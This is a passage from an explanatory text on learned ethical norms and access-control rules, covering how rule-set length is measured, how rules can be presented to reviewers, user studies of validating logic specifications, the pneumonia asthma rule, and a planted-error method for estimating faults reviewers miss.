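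| Amazon, Kaggle dataset (same paper) | 32,000 requests | Permissions learned from a real log | 20 with the new algorithm, 1,055 with Rhapsody | WSC 44 and 2,431 |

The length of a learned rule set therefore depends heavily on the algorithm, and is a weaker measure of how complicated the norms are than one might expect. Kumar and colleagues found the same with a log of 800 entries. They got 50 rules from a language model, 20 when they first merged repeated entries, and 11 from a mining algorithm.

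Even a short rule set may be hard to understand. Kumar and colleagues call mined rules "mostly incomprehensible to non-experts", but they did not test this judgement on people.

### Why rule sets grow

Exceptions lengthen a rule set most when the rule language cannot express them. The 2020 paper uses two versions of the university policy, one with negated conditions. Rhapsody, which cannot learn negated conditions, needed 132 rules for the version without them and 385 for the version with them. The paper's own algorithm can learn them, and its rule count rose from 7 to 10.

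Xu and Stoller's algorithm, which cannot use "not" in its rules, returned ten rules for both versions, but its F-score fell from 66% to 16%. (The F-score combines wrongly granted and wrongly refused requests into one number, and 100% is perfect.) Without "not", the rules became either much longer or much less accurate.

Noise can add rules that only reproduce mistakes. When someone changes jobs and keeps an old permission, that permission rarely fits a general pattern, so the algorithm tends to write a narrow rule for it. Xu and Stoller remove rules whose quality falls below a threshold and report the permissions behind them as suspected errors. In their 2013 tests, the mined policies stayed at least 98% similar to the originals even with 12% noise added. However, they chose the thresholds that best recovered the errors they had added, and a real administrator would not know where the errors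 were.

When the rules are norms, this remedy could remove real exceptions along with the mistakes. If the hospital case were one record among thousands about speeding drivers, such a filter might well discard it.

Noise can make rules longer without increasing their number. In the 2020 paper, reversing 10% of the decisions in the project-management log raised WSC from 55 to 81, while the number of rules fell from 17 to 15. The algorithm builds its rules from a limited number of clusters, which may be why the noise did not add rules.

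A finer vocabulary lets the learner draw more distinctions. In the driving example, two extra duties and wider scales raised the number of possible combinations from 125 to 18,225. But the right new term can shorten a rule set. A constraint that the user and the resource belong to the same department lets one rule cover every department, whereas a policy built on job roles may need a separate role for each.

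The length of a rule set also depends on the form its rules can take. When Xu and Stoller gave their sample policies to Progol, an ILP system, it could not put several values into one condition, so it wrote several rules instead.

### What a limit on length costs

The driving principle needs four disjuncts to fit all six verdicts. Four are enough because the collision disjunct is redundant. Three are too few because the lane change, drifting, speeding and pedestrian cases (1, 2, 5 and 6) each need their own. For any two of these cases, taking the lower value on each duty gives (0, 0, −2, 0, 0). A disjunct that covers both cases cannot set any bound higher than these values, so it must also accept (0, 0, −2, 0, 0). But the principle has to reject that list, because it is the reverse of the lane-change verdict. A principle limited to three disjuncts must therefore get at least one verdict wrong.

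Policy-mining algorithms usually put a price on length instead of setting a fixed limit. Xu and Stoller's 2014 score, where lower is better, is

Q = WSC + w_o × (extra permissions ÷ number of users) + w_u × (missed permissions, weighted by frequency).

Extra permissions are those the rules grant but the log does not contain, and missed permissions are those in the log that the rules do not grant. In the experiments, w_o is 35 for a complete log. Suppose there are 100 users and the weights in WSC are all 1. Each extra permission then adds 0.35 points to the total, while deleting a condition subtracts one point. The deletion therefore lowers the total if it lets in two extra permissions (0.70) but not three (1.05). If the log contains only 60% of the permissions, w_o falls to 15, and the deletion lowers the total with up to six extra permissions. Allowing more of them is reasonable when the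 log is incomplete, because many will be legitimate permissions that nobody used.

For synthetic policies that were more complicated than necessary, the mined versions had a 17% lower WSC than the originals and granted almost exactly the same permissions.

However, the score does not depend on what a permission is for. Wrongly granting access to a lecture timetable counts as much as wrongly granting access to a medical record. The score also weights missed permissions by how often people use them, so missing a rarely needed one, such as emergency access, affects it least. A score like this would suit norms badly, because many exceptions exist for rare and serious situations.

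Shortening can also do damage that appears only later. In Xu and Stoller's health-care policy, the algorithm dropped from four rules the condition that the resource must be an item in a health record. The condition made no difference at the time, because the rules also referred to a resource's topic and only health-record items had topics. If someone later gives topics to another kind of resource, the shorter rules could grant access to that as well. To prevent this, Xu and Stoller let users name attributes that the algorithm must keep. When they did this for the resource type, the algorithm reproduced the original policy exactly.

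Combining length and fit in a single score can hide how long a rule set is. The 2020 paper compares each policy's WSC with that of the longest policy the log allows, which has a separate rule for every granted request. For the university log, the longest policy has 231,000 rules with 11 attributes each, giving a WSC of about 2.5 million. The mined policy's WSC is 91, but even a WSC of 9,100 would be negligible by comparison. A policy a hundred times longer would therefore get almost the same quality score if it fitted equally well, although few people could review it.

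Good scores for fit also need checking against the share of requests that were granted. In the Kaggle log that share was about 94%, so a single rule permitting everything would have an accuracy of about 94% and an F-score of about 97%. The 20 rules scored about the same as that single rule, with 94% accuracy and an F-score of 97%, while Rhapsody's 1,055 rules reached 84% and 91%. The UCI log is a fairer test because only about half of its requests had been granted. On that log, 24 rules reached 98% accuracy and Rhapsody's 466 rules reached 71%, although the experiment covered only the eight most requested permissions.

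## Putting learned rules into a form people can read

After measuring a rule set, an engineer still has to decide how to present it to reviewers. This includes naming the predicates, ordering the clauses, choosing a format such as a formula, a tree or restricted English, and deciding whether to show the cases behind each clause. Each choice can change what readers think the rules mean, even if it does not change what the rules imply. Nearly all the experiments on these effects use formal rules that are not norms, some learned and some written by hand, so their results apply to learned norms only by analogy.

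### Names and order

A predicate's name may be a reader's only clue to what a condition means, although the learner treats it as an arbitrary string. In the care-home rules, `harmless_delay` sounds like a clinician's judgement, but its definition covers any low-risk dose that is less than four hours late. A nurse who reads only the learned clauses might approve a wider exception than she intended. The name `low_risk_and_under_4_hours_late` is clumsier but harder to misread.

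Names can also mislead trained users. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how a system may behave over time. In Electrum, a modelling language that includes LTL, the operator `after` takes one statement and means that it holds in the next state. Some students put `after` between two statements, as in English. Electrum treated a blank space as "and", so it accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning. The researchers renamed the operator `next_state`, and their data suggest this helped.

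Some ILP systems invent predicates. When a combination of conditions recurs, the system defines it once and reuses it under a label such as `p1`. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested whether invented predicates help readers. Their participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. The students read hand-written programs for four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The relation was always labelled `p`. Some students saw `father` and `mother` in the conditions, and others saw `q1` and `q2`. Each student saw two of the four programs with an extra predicate for "parent", and answered seven questions about each program.

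The researchers conclude that meaningful names made the programs easier to understand. The extra predicate mostly made no difference. It came closest to helping with great-grandparent, where it cut eight clauses to three, but only among students who saw meaningless names and answered the questions before trying to name the relation (p = 0.09).

Students who could say what `p` stood for scored higher. On the grandparent program, they scored 6.56 out of 7, against 5.04 for those who gave a wrong name. On the grandfather program, 46 of the 78 students gave a wrong name but still answered 5.15 questions correctly on average. A reviewer can therefore predict most of what a rule implies while being mistaken about what the rule is.

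The order of the clauses doesn't affect what the care-home rules imply, so the engineer can arrange them to suit the reader. (In a decision list, where the first matching rule wins, moving a rule can change verdicts.) It seems sensible to put each exception directly under the rule it cancels and to explain a term before using it. The nearest evidence comes from *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, in which Ai and colleagues (2022) taught crowd workers to merge two ordered rows of fruit and to sort an unordered row, using a balance to compare weights. Their ILP system needed five clauses for sorting from scratch and three once it had learned merging, because sorting is simpler to define in terms of merging.

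Of 124 participants, the researchers analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. Those who learned merging first did better at sorting (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Explanations generated from the learned rules for merging had no significant effect on either task. But everyone took the sorting test last, so those who learned sorting first also had longer to forget it. The order of lessons is also only loosely comparable to the order of lines on a page.

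### One clause in three formats

The speed disjunct of GenEth's driving principle is a learned norm short enough to show in full. Written as a logic program, it looks like this:

```
preferable(A, B) :-
    difference(speed, A, B, S), S >= 1,
    difference(harm, A, B, H),  H >= -1.
```

As a tree, it becomes two questions:

```
Is A at least 1 degree better than B at keeping to the speed limit?
|-- no:  this clause does not apply
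`-- yes: Is A more than 1 degree worse than B at preventing harm to people?
         |-- yes: this clause does not apply
         `-- no:  A is preferable to B
```

The third format is controlled English, which limits grammar and vocabulary so that a program can translate each sentence into exactly one formula. SLEEC, a language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, works on this principle. In controlled English the clause might read:

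> Action A is preferable to action B if A is at least 1 degree better than B at keeping to the speed limit and at most 1 degree worse at preventing harm to people.

Each format has its own weaknesses. Readers of the formula can easily overlook the minus sign, which turns a requirement into a tolerance. The English version states the tolerance explicitly, but a page of such sentences is tedious to read and makes it hard to compare clauses. The tree suits someone working through a single case, but its "no" branches can look like verdicts against A when they only mean that another clause may determine the outcome. A tree for the whole principle would avoid this, but it would repeat some questions on several branches.

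No single format has proved best in experiments. Muggleton and colleagues review several that used classification rules rather than norms. In one, by Huysmans and colleagues (2011), people were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats tested. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) found that people rated trees as more understandable than rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) compared decision lists with decision sets, whose rules a reader can apply separately, and people answered questions about the sets faster and more accurately. All of these tasks were about understanding or using a model. When researchers later tested validation, format made no significant difference.

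### Linking each condition to the cases behind it

GenEth's graph links each case to the disjunct that covers it, so the speed disjunct is linked only to the speeding case. Its tolerance for harm comes from the hospital case, but readers cannot trace it there because the graph links that case to the harm disjunct.

A more useful link would show what each condition excludes. The engineer can find this by deleting one condition at a time and listing the reversed verdicts that the disjunct would then accept. It also helps to try other bounds and see which fit the six cases equally well. The results for the speed disjunct are as follows.

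| Condition | Reversed verdicts it excludes | Bounds that fit equally well |
|---|---|---|
| speed ≥ 1 | Lane change, drifting, speeding | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| harm ≥ −1 | Hospital | −1 or 0 |

A reviewer should start with the last column. No case determines whether the car should take over from a driver who is only slightly over the limit, since a bound of 4 would fit the verdicts as well as the learned bound of 1. The cases also don't determine whether the car may accept a slightly greater risk to people to slow down. An ethicist who sees only "speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1" could easily assume that somebody had judged both questions.

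### When reading a learned rule helps

Muggleton and colleagues also ran the experiment that people most often cite for the readability of ILP. They disguised the grandparent relation as an invented chemistry problem and gave it to 43 students who knew Prolog. One group of 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples. Thirteen attempted an answer, and the researchers left the only student who got it right out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7 before seeing the rules that the ILP system Metagol had learned, and 5.24 afterwards. Practice cannot account for the whole gain, because the 21 students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower.

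Correct rules can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, had an ILP system learn how to win at noughts and crosses. Three trials of the ordinary game with undergraduates, school pupils and crowd workers showed no consistent effect. The researchers then disguised the game as one about capturing islands, so that people could not rely on experience. They recruited 90 crowd workers and analysed the 58 with middling initial scores. Half of these only practised, while the other half also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had translated from the learned rules with some adjustments by hand.

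The explanations helped with positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028) and made no difference to those that could be won in one. On positions that needed three moves, people did worse after reading the explanations (p = 0.005). A separate group of students was too small to support a conclusion, with seven students who saw explanations and two who did not.

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", a range within which a learned rule can help. They conjecture that a rule does harm if the space of possible rules a person must search to grasp it is larger than

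B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

Here m is the number of rule templates, p the number of predicates, j the largest number of conditions in a clause, and n the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can take in. For the game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each clause multiplies the total by 32. The researchers used what participants wrote about their strategies to put n at two for crowd workers, which gives about 1,000 possible programs, and four for students, which gives about 1,000,000. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out, which gives about 34 billion possible programs.

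The formula only tests whether the rule has more than n clauses, because m, p and j have the same values for the rule and for the limit. The researchers took n from the same experiment that the window is meant to explain, so it would be unwise to conclude that reviewers can cope with four clauses but not five.

The window's other bound is that a rule brings no benefit if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem without it. This would explain why the one-move rule didn't help. The two-move rule avoided this because the researchers had given the learner the term "pair", meaning two marks in a line whose third square is empty. A player could look for a move that leaves two pairs for herself and none for her opponent, without working through the opponent's replies. Adding a well-chosen term to the learner's background knowledge can therefore help readers more than shortening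 the rule.

These ILP experiments measure whether people can learn a concept or a skill from rules, or use the rules correctly, but not whether they notice that a rule is wrong. A reader who did as well as the chemistry students would follow a learned norm accurately even if it contained a mistake.

### Length, new terms and time

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments designed to find out which features make rules hard to use. The researchers wrote rule sets by hand to resemble learned ones, and used two invented settings, recommending meals to aliens and prescribing medicines for them, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They varied the number and length of the lines, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same conditions recurred. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether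 a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would alter the answer. The researchers recorded response time, accuracy and how easy participants found the rules to use.

New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, across the tasks and in both settings. An engineer can shorten a rule set by naming a recurring combination of conditions, but the reader then has another definition to look up or remember. An earlier report on the same kind of rules, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), predicted that adding concepts would slow readers down for this reason. Lage and colleagues predicted that readers would still be quicker with a named combination than with the same combination left unnamed inside long clauses.

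The other studies they review suggest that length is not the whole problem. One found that people had more trouble predicting the output of longer models of housing prices, but two others found that larger models can sometimes be easier to interpret. In their own experiments, participants only checked a recommendation against the rules, not whether the rules matched what anybody wanted.

Rules that involve time pose extra difficulties, which remain even after training. Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers who had already encountered linear temporal logic (LTL) to translate between English and short formulas about simple things such as coloured lights.

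| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Many of the errors would matter in a norm. Suppose a rule requires the care-home robot to keep reminding a resident until a nurse arrives. In LTL, "remind until nurse" is true only if a nurse eventually arrives, so if nobody comes, the robot breaks the rule even if it never stops reminding. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud missed this feature of "until" when reading formulas, as did two of the researchers. People also often read "always" into formulas that lacked it, or left it out when they wrote their own. Without "always", a formula such as "the door is locked" applies only to the first moment.

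None of these formulas was a norm or came from a learner, and participants had no tools to test their answers. But the study starts from a real error that people missed. At a research talk on using LTL in robot planning, the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it.

### Paraphrases and the round trip

A paraphrase in ordinary English saves reviewers from having to read the formula, but they then approve the paraphrase while the machine follows the formula. Anderson and Anderson's published paraphrase of the driving principle left out an entire disjunct. A language model can now paraphrase every clause in a rule set within minutes, but the experiments above did not test such paraphrases, and readers can't tell from fluent prose whether it is faithful. Researchers in the LTL study got 15% of their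 translations into English wrong, which gives a rough idea of how well people do the same job.

A round-trip check can catch many unfaithful paraphrases:

1. A language model turns the clause into English.
2. A person or a second model, without seeing the clause, turns the English back into logic using the same list of predicates.
3. A program compares the two formulas and prints any situation in which they give different results.

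The speed disjunct could be paraphrased like this (the wording is invented): "Prefer the action that keeps better to the speed limit, unless it is worse at preventing harm to people." Translated back, this becomes "speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ 0", but the learned bound on harm is −1. Both versions give the right verdict on all six training cases, so testing the paraphrase on those cases would not reveal the difference. Checking all 18,225 combinations of differentials does reveal it. The two versions of the disjunct disagree on 900 combinations, and in 140 of these no other disjunct is satisfied, so the verdict of the whole rule changes.

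In each of the 140 cases, the learned rule favours both actions, while the paraphrase favours only the one that is safer for people. Many reviewers would prefer the paraphrase. They would then approve a rule that the car does not follow, and the mistake in the learned rule would go uncorrected because it does not appear in the paraphrase.

With richer rules, there may be too many situations to list, so a solver would have to search for one in which the formulas differ. The comparison must also include the background definitions. Otherwise, it will treat two uses of `harmless_delay` as equal even if the English describes the term wrongly.

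This check can pass a paraphrase that misleads readers, especially when the rule has an exception. Suppose a model paraphrases the care-home clause as "notify a nurse if a resident refuses a dose, unless the delay is harmless". A translator who knows logic programming would turn the exception back into `not harmless_delay(X)`, which matches the original. But a nurse might not realise that the delay has to be on record as harmless. "Unless the records show that the delay is harmless" would be a better paraphrase, but both wordings translate back to the same code. Someone has to test the wording on readers, for example by asking them what the robot will do when the record is blank.

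Errors in translating back can also raise false alarms. Writing LTL from English was harder than the reverse for every group in the study, so a mismatch may mean that the paraphrase was fine and the translator made a mistake. To help settle this, the engineer can compare the English directly with the situation that the program prints.

### Principles learned in plain language

Another approach, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), uses no formulas. It starts from pairs of texts in which a person or a model has marked the better one. A language model proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each remaining principle helps a language model reproduce the original choices. The principles that help most form a short list called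 a constitution. These learned principles state what to prefer, so they are closer to norms than the rules in the experiments above, but they rank texts and do not govern an agent's conduct.

Anyone can read such a list, but its effect depends on which person or model applies it. Findeis and colleagues tested this by reversing the verdicts in a set of human preferences, so that a model could score well only by following the principles over its default judgments. With constitutions learned from 65 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed verdicts on new pairs, compared with 27% without a constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance. Newer models would probably follow the principles more reliably, but two models could still interpret "more polite" differently, whereas "speed ≥ 1" gives the same result on any computer that runs it correctly.

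By default, the method also discards principles relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, to avoid overly specific ones. For norms, this risks removing rare exceptions, just as filtering out noise does. The researchers acknowledge that a constitution may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and that many different constitutions could fit the same data.

An ethicist or a care-home manager can edit a principle written as a sentence without an engineer, but finding out what the edit does is harder. A program can find every situation in which two versions of a formula differ, but to compare two versions of a sentence, the team can only have a model apply both to a sample of cases. The team then has to repeat the test when it changes the model.

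## Reviewing the rules and measuring how many errors reviewers miss

Once the rules are in a readable form, an ethicist and an operator have to decide whether they are the rules people want. To measure how well reviewers can do this, researchers can give them rules whose faults are already known. Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre in the United States, did this with members of the public and a few specialists in formal logic. The researchers supplied formal rules for a robot's behaviour in a simple game. These rules were not ethical norms, and no program had learned them.

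### Will these rules always win the game?

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 adults to validate rules for a blue team playing capture the flag on a grid. Blue wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding red robots, which never move. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which specifies what must hold and when. `G[0,30]` means a condition holds at every step from 0 to 30, and `F[0,20]` means it holds at at least one step from 0 to 20.

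This invented specification shows why the task is difficult:

```
F[0,20](at_flag) and G[0,30](not next_to_red)
```

For example, a specification might require a robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and keep away from red for 30 steps. The robot could satisfy it and win by carrying the flag home, but it could also reach the flag, stand still and lose. In the experiment, a specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it won, so this one would be invalid.

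Participants chose between three answers: the specification is valid, it is invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or it is invalid because some plan satisfies it and still loses. They first read an explanation of the notation and did practice questions with feedback. Each participant then judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a pool of 60, half of which were valid. The researchers paid 67 cents for each correct answer and a $25 bonus for the best score.

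On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone who answered "valid" every time could have expected to get 50%.

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. Complexity had no significant effect either, although the specifications ranged from 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues did see a slight trend towards more mistakes on complex specifications, and they think stronger influences may have hidden a real effect of complexity.

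Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, but wrong more often than right on those that allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large (Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, was 0.82 and −1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the invented example, a reviewer who pictures the sensible robot would likewise approve the rule. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues' study of linear temporal logic, in which people judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. They found a similar weakness in spotting mismatches.

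Participants were barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (*d* = 0.09). The 13 who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (ρ = 0.28). A team therefore can't rely on its reviewers to say which of their approvals need a second look.

Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable to people. Three cited social science research to support their methods. None tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

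### Asking reviewers to show their work

Making reviewers work through examples might stop them from approving a rule too quickly. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a similar game, in which the robot has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid.

The researchers compared three groups. The control group judged whether a specification was valid without drawing paths for the robot. The other two groups had to draw paths before answering. They needed three winning paths that satisfied the specification to call it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification.

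| Group | Average correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.453). Drawing paths roughly doubled the time and did not clearly improve the answers. But the groups were small and had only one session, so the experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit or one that comes with practice.

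The paths participants drew help explain why the extra work achieved so little. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. But when a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that satisfied it. A reviewer can understand a rule well enough to draw three winning paths that obey it, without ever looking for a path that obeys it and still loses.

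One participant took a more promising approach by imagining a robot that was trying to get caught and asking whether the rules would prevent it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, might be better at validation than specialists in logic, but they have not tested this.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the two averages that reviewers improved from 45% to 65%. The experiments differed in several ways:

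| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55, of whom 43 counted towards the scores |
| Specifications judged by each | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Average correct | 45% | 65% |

In the 2023 experiment, participants who recognized that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit, whereas in 2024 they would have earned a point. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who appeared to have given up and four who had been thinking aloud. A simple correction for guessing, which assumes that people either know the answer or pick one at random, reduces the scores to about 18% and 30%. But the 2023 participants favored "valid" rather than picking at random, so even the corrected scores are not comparable.

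The later experiment also weakens the evidence that reviewers are biased towards acceptance, because whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. But with 43 people and ten specifications each, the experiment could have missed a moderate bias. Reviewers may well accept bad rules too readily, but the size of the problem seems to depend on the task and how the question is asked.

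### The rule that asthma lowers risk

People sometimes catch a bad rule by reading it. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay out of hospital. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the project's rule learner, which was trained on the records of 9,847 patients. One of its rules classed patients as low risk if they were under 23 and had enough oxygen in their blood. The project's rules predicted deaths rather than prescribing what anyone ought to do.

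*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule-based system also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. But a program that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home could have kept people with asthma from getting that care.

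Testing the rule on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same treatment. Ambrosino and colleagues saw that, because their records covered only people admitted to hospital, any model learned from them relied on the assumption that patients at low risk in hospital would be equally safe at home.

According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, machine-learning researchers spotted the asthma rule, though people often credit doctors. The researchers found the rule surprising and asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors thought it over and explained why the pattern was probably real. The researchers could tell without medical training that something was odd, but they needed the doctors to explain it.

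This rule was easy to catch partly because it had one condition and one conclusion, so nobody had to work out how it interacted with other conditions. It also contradicted the doctors' firm belief that asthma is a serious risk factor in pneumonia. The lane disjunct in GenEth's driving principle is just as short, but its fault is a missing limit, so it contradicts nothing that a reader believes.

The project's researchers did not notice every pattern of this kind. Reviewing a rule set can reveal a problem in the data only if one of the rules reflects it. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable type of model on the pneumonia data, they found that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspect that these patients, too, get care earlier and more aggressively. In his 2017 account, Caruana says that nobody noticed the chest-pain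 pattern in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rule about it. He believes that the project's neural network, which nobody could read, had also learned the pattern.

The asthma rule shows that reviewers can catch a dangerous rule. But nobody recorded how many other misleading rules the project team read and accepted, so this case cannot show how often reviewers catch dangerous ones.

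The asthma example also shows that reviewers need to know what a rule will be used for. Caruana points out that an insurer could rightly use the asthma rule to forecast deaths, because the forecast concerns patients who will receive the usual care. Using the same rule to help decide who receives that care is dangerous.

### Seeing how a model works can distract from its mistakes

Experiments with a simpler kind of model give some reason to doubt that a nurse would notice more of the robot's mistakes if she could see the rule behind every alert. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 laypeople for four experiments on estimating apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a formula fitted to sales data, not a set of logical rules or a norm.

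All participants saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the formula, which in its shorter version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. As expected, those who saw the shorter formula were best at predicting the model's output.

The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms that the formula priced far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. This also happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices, and in the fourth.

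This difference did not appear in the third experiment. Participants had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, which may have led them to look more closely at each apartment. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some participants a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among those who saw the warning, people who could see the formula did not differ significantly from people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the odd apartment.

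The result applies more directly to a nurse handling a stream of alerts than to an ethicist who has set aside time to look for faults. Access to the rules hindered people who were trying to use the model, but it helped the researchers, who were trying to break it. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the formula and noticing that it put an unreasonable value on bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black-box model.

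### How far a game resembles a norm

Seeing whether a robot reaches a flag takes no moral judgement, and most learned norms have no time steps, so an ethicist could fairly object that the task is not about ethics. Siu and colleagues do not treat their results as an estimate of how people would perform with real robots, because their participants were new to the task, did not know how often such specifications are valid, and lost little by making a mistake. There is even less reason to use 45% or 65% as an estimate for norms.

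To validate the game rules, reviewers had to decide whether every plan that obeys them wins. Reviewers of a norm must similarly decide whether everything it allows or requires is acceptable. One good example does not settle either question. The lane disjunct gives a sensible verdict for a driver drifting on an empty road, and a reviewer who considers only that case will approve it.

Familiar subject matter could make norms easier or harder to review than game rules. The doctors' knowledge made the asthma rule stand out. But Siu and colleagues describe research by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in Z, a language for specifying software. When a specification referred to real-world things, these experts tended to reason from everyday assumptions about them instead of from the logic. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with a name such as `harmless_delay`.

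Hurley and colleagues expect worse results on harder tasks, because people struggled even when the aim was as simple as winning a game. This is plausible where the aim is vague, but less convincing where reviewers have strong, relevant knowledge, as the doctors did.

The biggest difference is that the game has known correct answers. Two ethicists may disagree about whether a rule is wrong, and no computer can settle the disagreement. The Ethical Turing Test compared only verdicts on cases, so a team that wants to know how many faults its reviewers notice has to create some known errors.

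### Estimating what a review has missed

Planted errors make this possible. The following procedure adapts ideas from the experiments above, and nobody in those experiments tested it on norms:

1. Someone outside the review plants known errors in a copy of the rule set and keeps a sealed list of them. A second person confirms that each change really makes the rules worse.
2. Before they see the rules, the reviewers write down their own verdicts on a set of cases, including some unusual ones.
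3. Each reviewer reads the rules alone. For every rule, the reviewer tries to think of a situation in which an agent obeys the rule and does something unacceptable.
4. The reviewers record each objection together with a case that illustrates it. Afterwards, the ethicist and the operator decide which objections identify real errors.
5. The team opens the sealed list, counts the planted errors that the reviewers found, and estimates how many real ones remain.
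6. The engineer discards the altered copy and makes any corrections in the original.

Suppose the team plants ten errors. The reviewers find six of them, along with nine real errors that nobody had planted. They have found 60% of the planted errors, so if real errors are equally hard to find, the nine are about 60% of the real ones:

total real errors ≈ 9 ÷ (6 ÷ 10) = 15

About six real errors are therefore still in the rule set. All these numbers are invented to show the method.

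The estimate is rough, because ten planted errors are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for six out of ten runs from about 26% to 88%, which means the total number of real errors could be anywhere from about ten, with one left to find, to about 34, with 25 left. If the reviewers had found 30 out of 50 planted errors, the range for the total would narrow to between 12 and 20. A short principle is too short to hold 50 planted errors, but the team could spread them over several copies and give each copy to a different reviewer.

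A more serious problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. People who plant errors tend to change what is already on the page, whereas the worst faults in a learned norm are often things the learner left out. The team should therefore plant several kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Example | What a reviewer must do to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed comparison | A delay counts as harmless if the dose is *more* than 4 hours late | Read the definition closely |
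| Wrong number | The limit for a harmless delay is 12 hours instead of 4 | Know what limit clinicians would accept |
| Missing exception | The robot notifies a nurse of every refusal, even if delay is harmless | Think of a refusal that needs no action |
| Missing safeguard | The speed disjunct has no limit on harm | Think of a driver with a good reason to speed |
| Missing rule | Nothing covers a resident who does not respond | Notice that a whole situation is absent |

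The team should also count each kind of error separately. Suppose that the ten planted errors were five visible mistakes and five omissions, and that the reviewers found all five visible mistakes but only one omission. Of the nine real errors they found, seven were visible and two were omissions. The estimate for visible errors is then 7 ÷ (5 ÷ 5) = 7, so none remain. The estimate for omissions is 2 ÷ (1 ÷ 5) = 10, so eight remain. The estimated total rises from 15 to 17, and all eight errors estimated to remain are omissions. The estimate for omissions is shaky because it depends heavily on the one planted omission that the reviewers happened to find, but it gives the team a reason to look for omissions next.

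A change meant to plant an error in a norm is an error only if the original rule was better, a difficulty that does not arise in a game. For example, someone who added the condition "harm ≥ −1" to the lane disjunct, intending to plant a mistake, would have repaired it. A second person therefore has to confirm each change.

The team should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to every rule will find every planted error that appears in one. It should expect the test to overstate somewhat how well reviewers catch errors, because reviewers who know the file contains planted errors will probably read it more suspiciously than they would read an ordinary update six months later.

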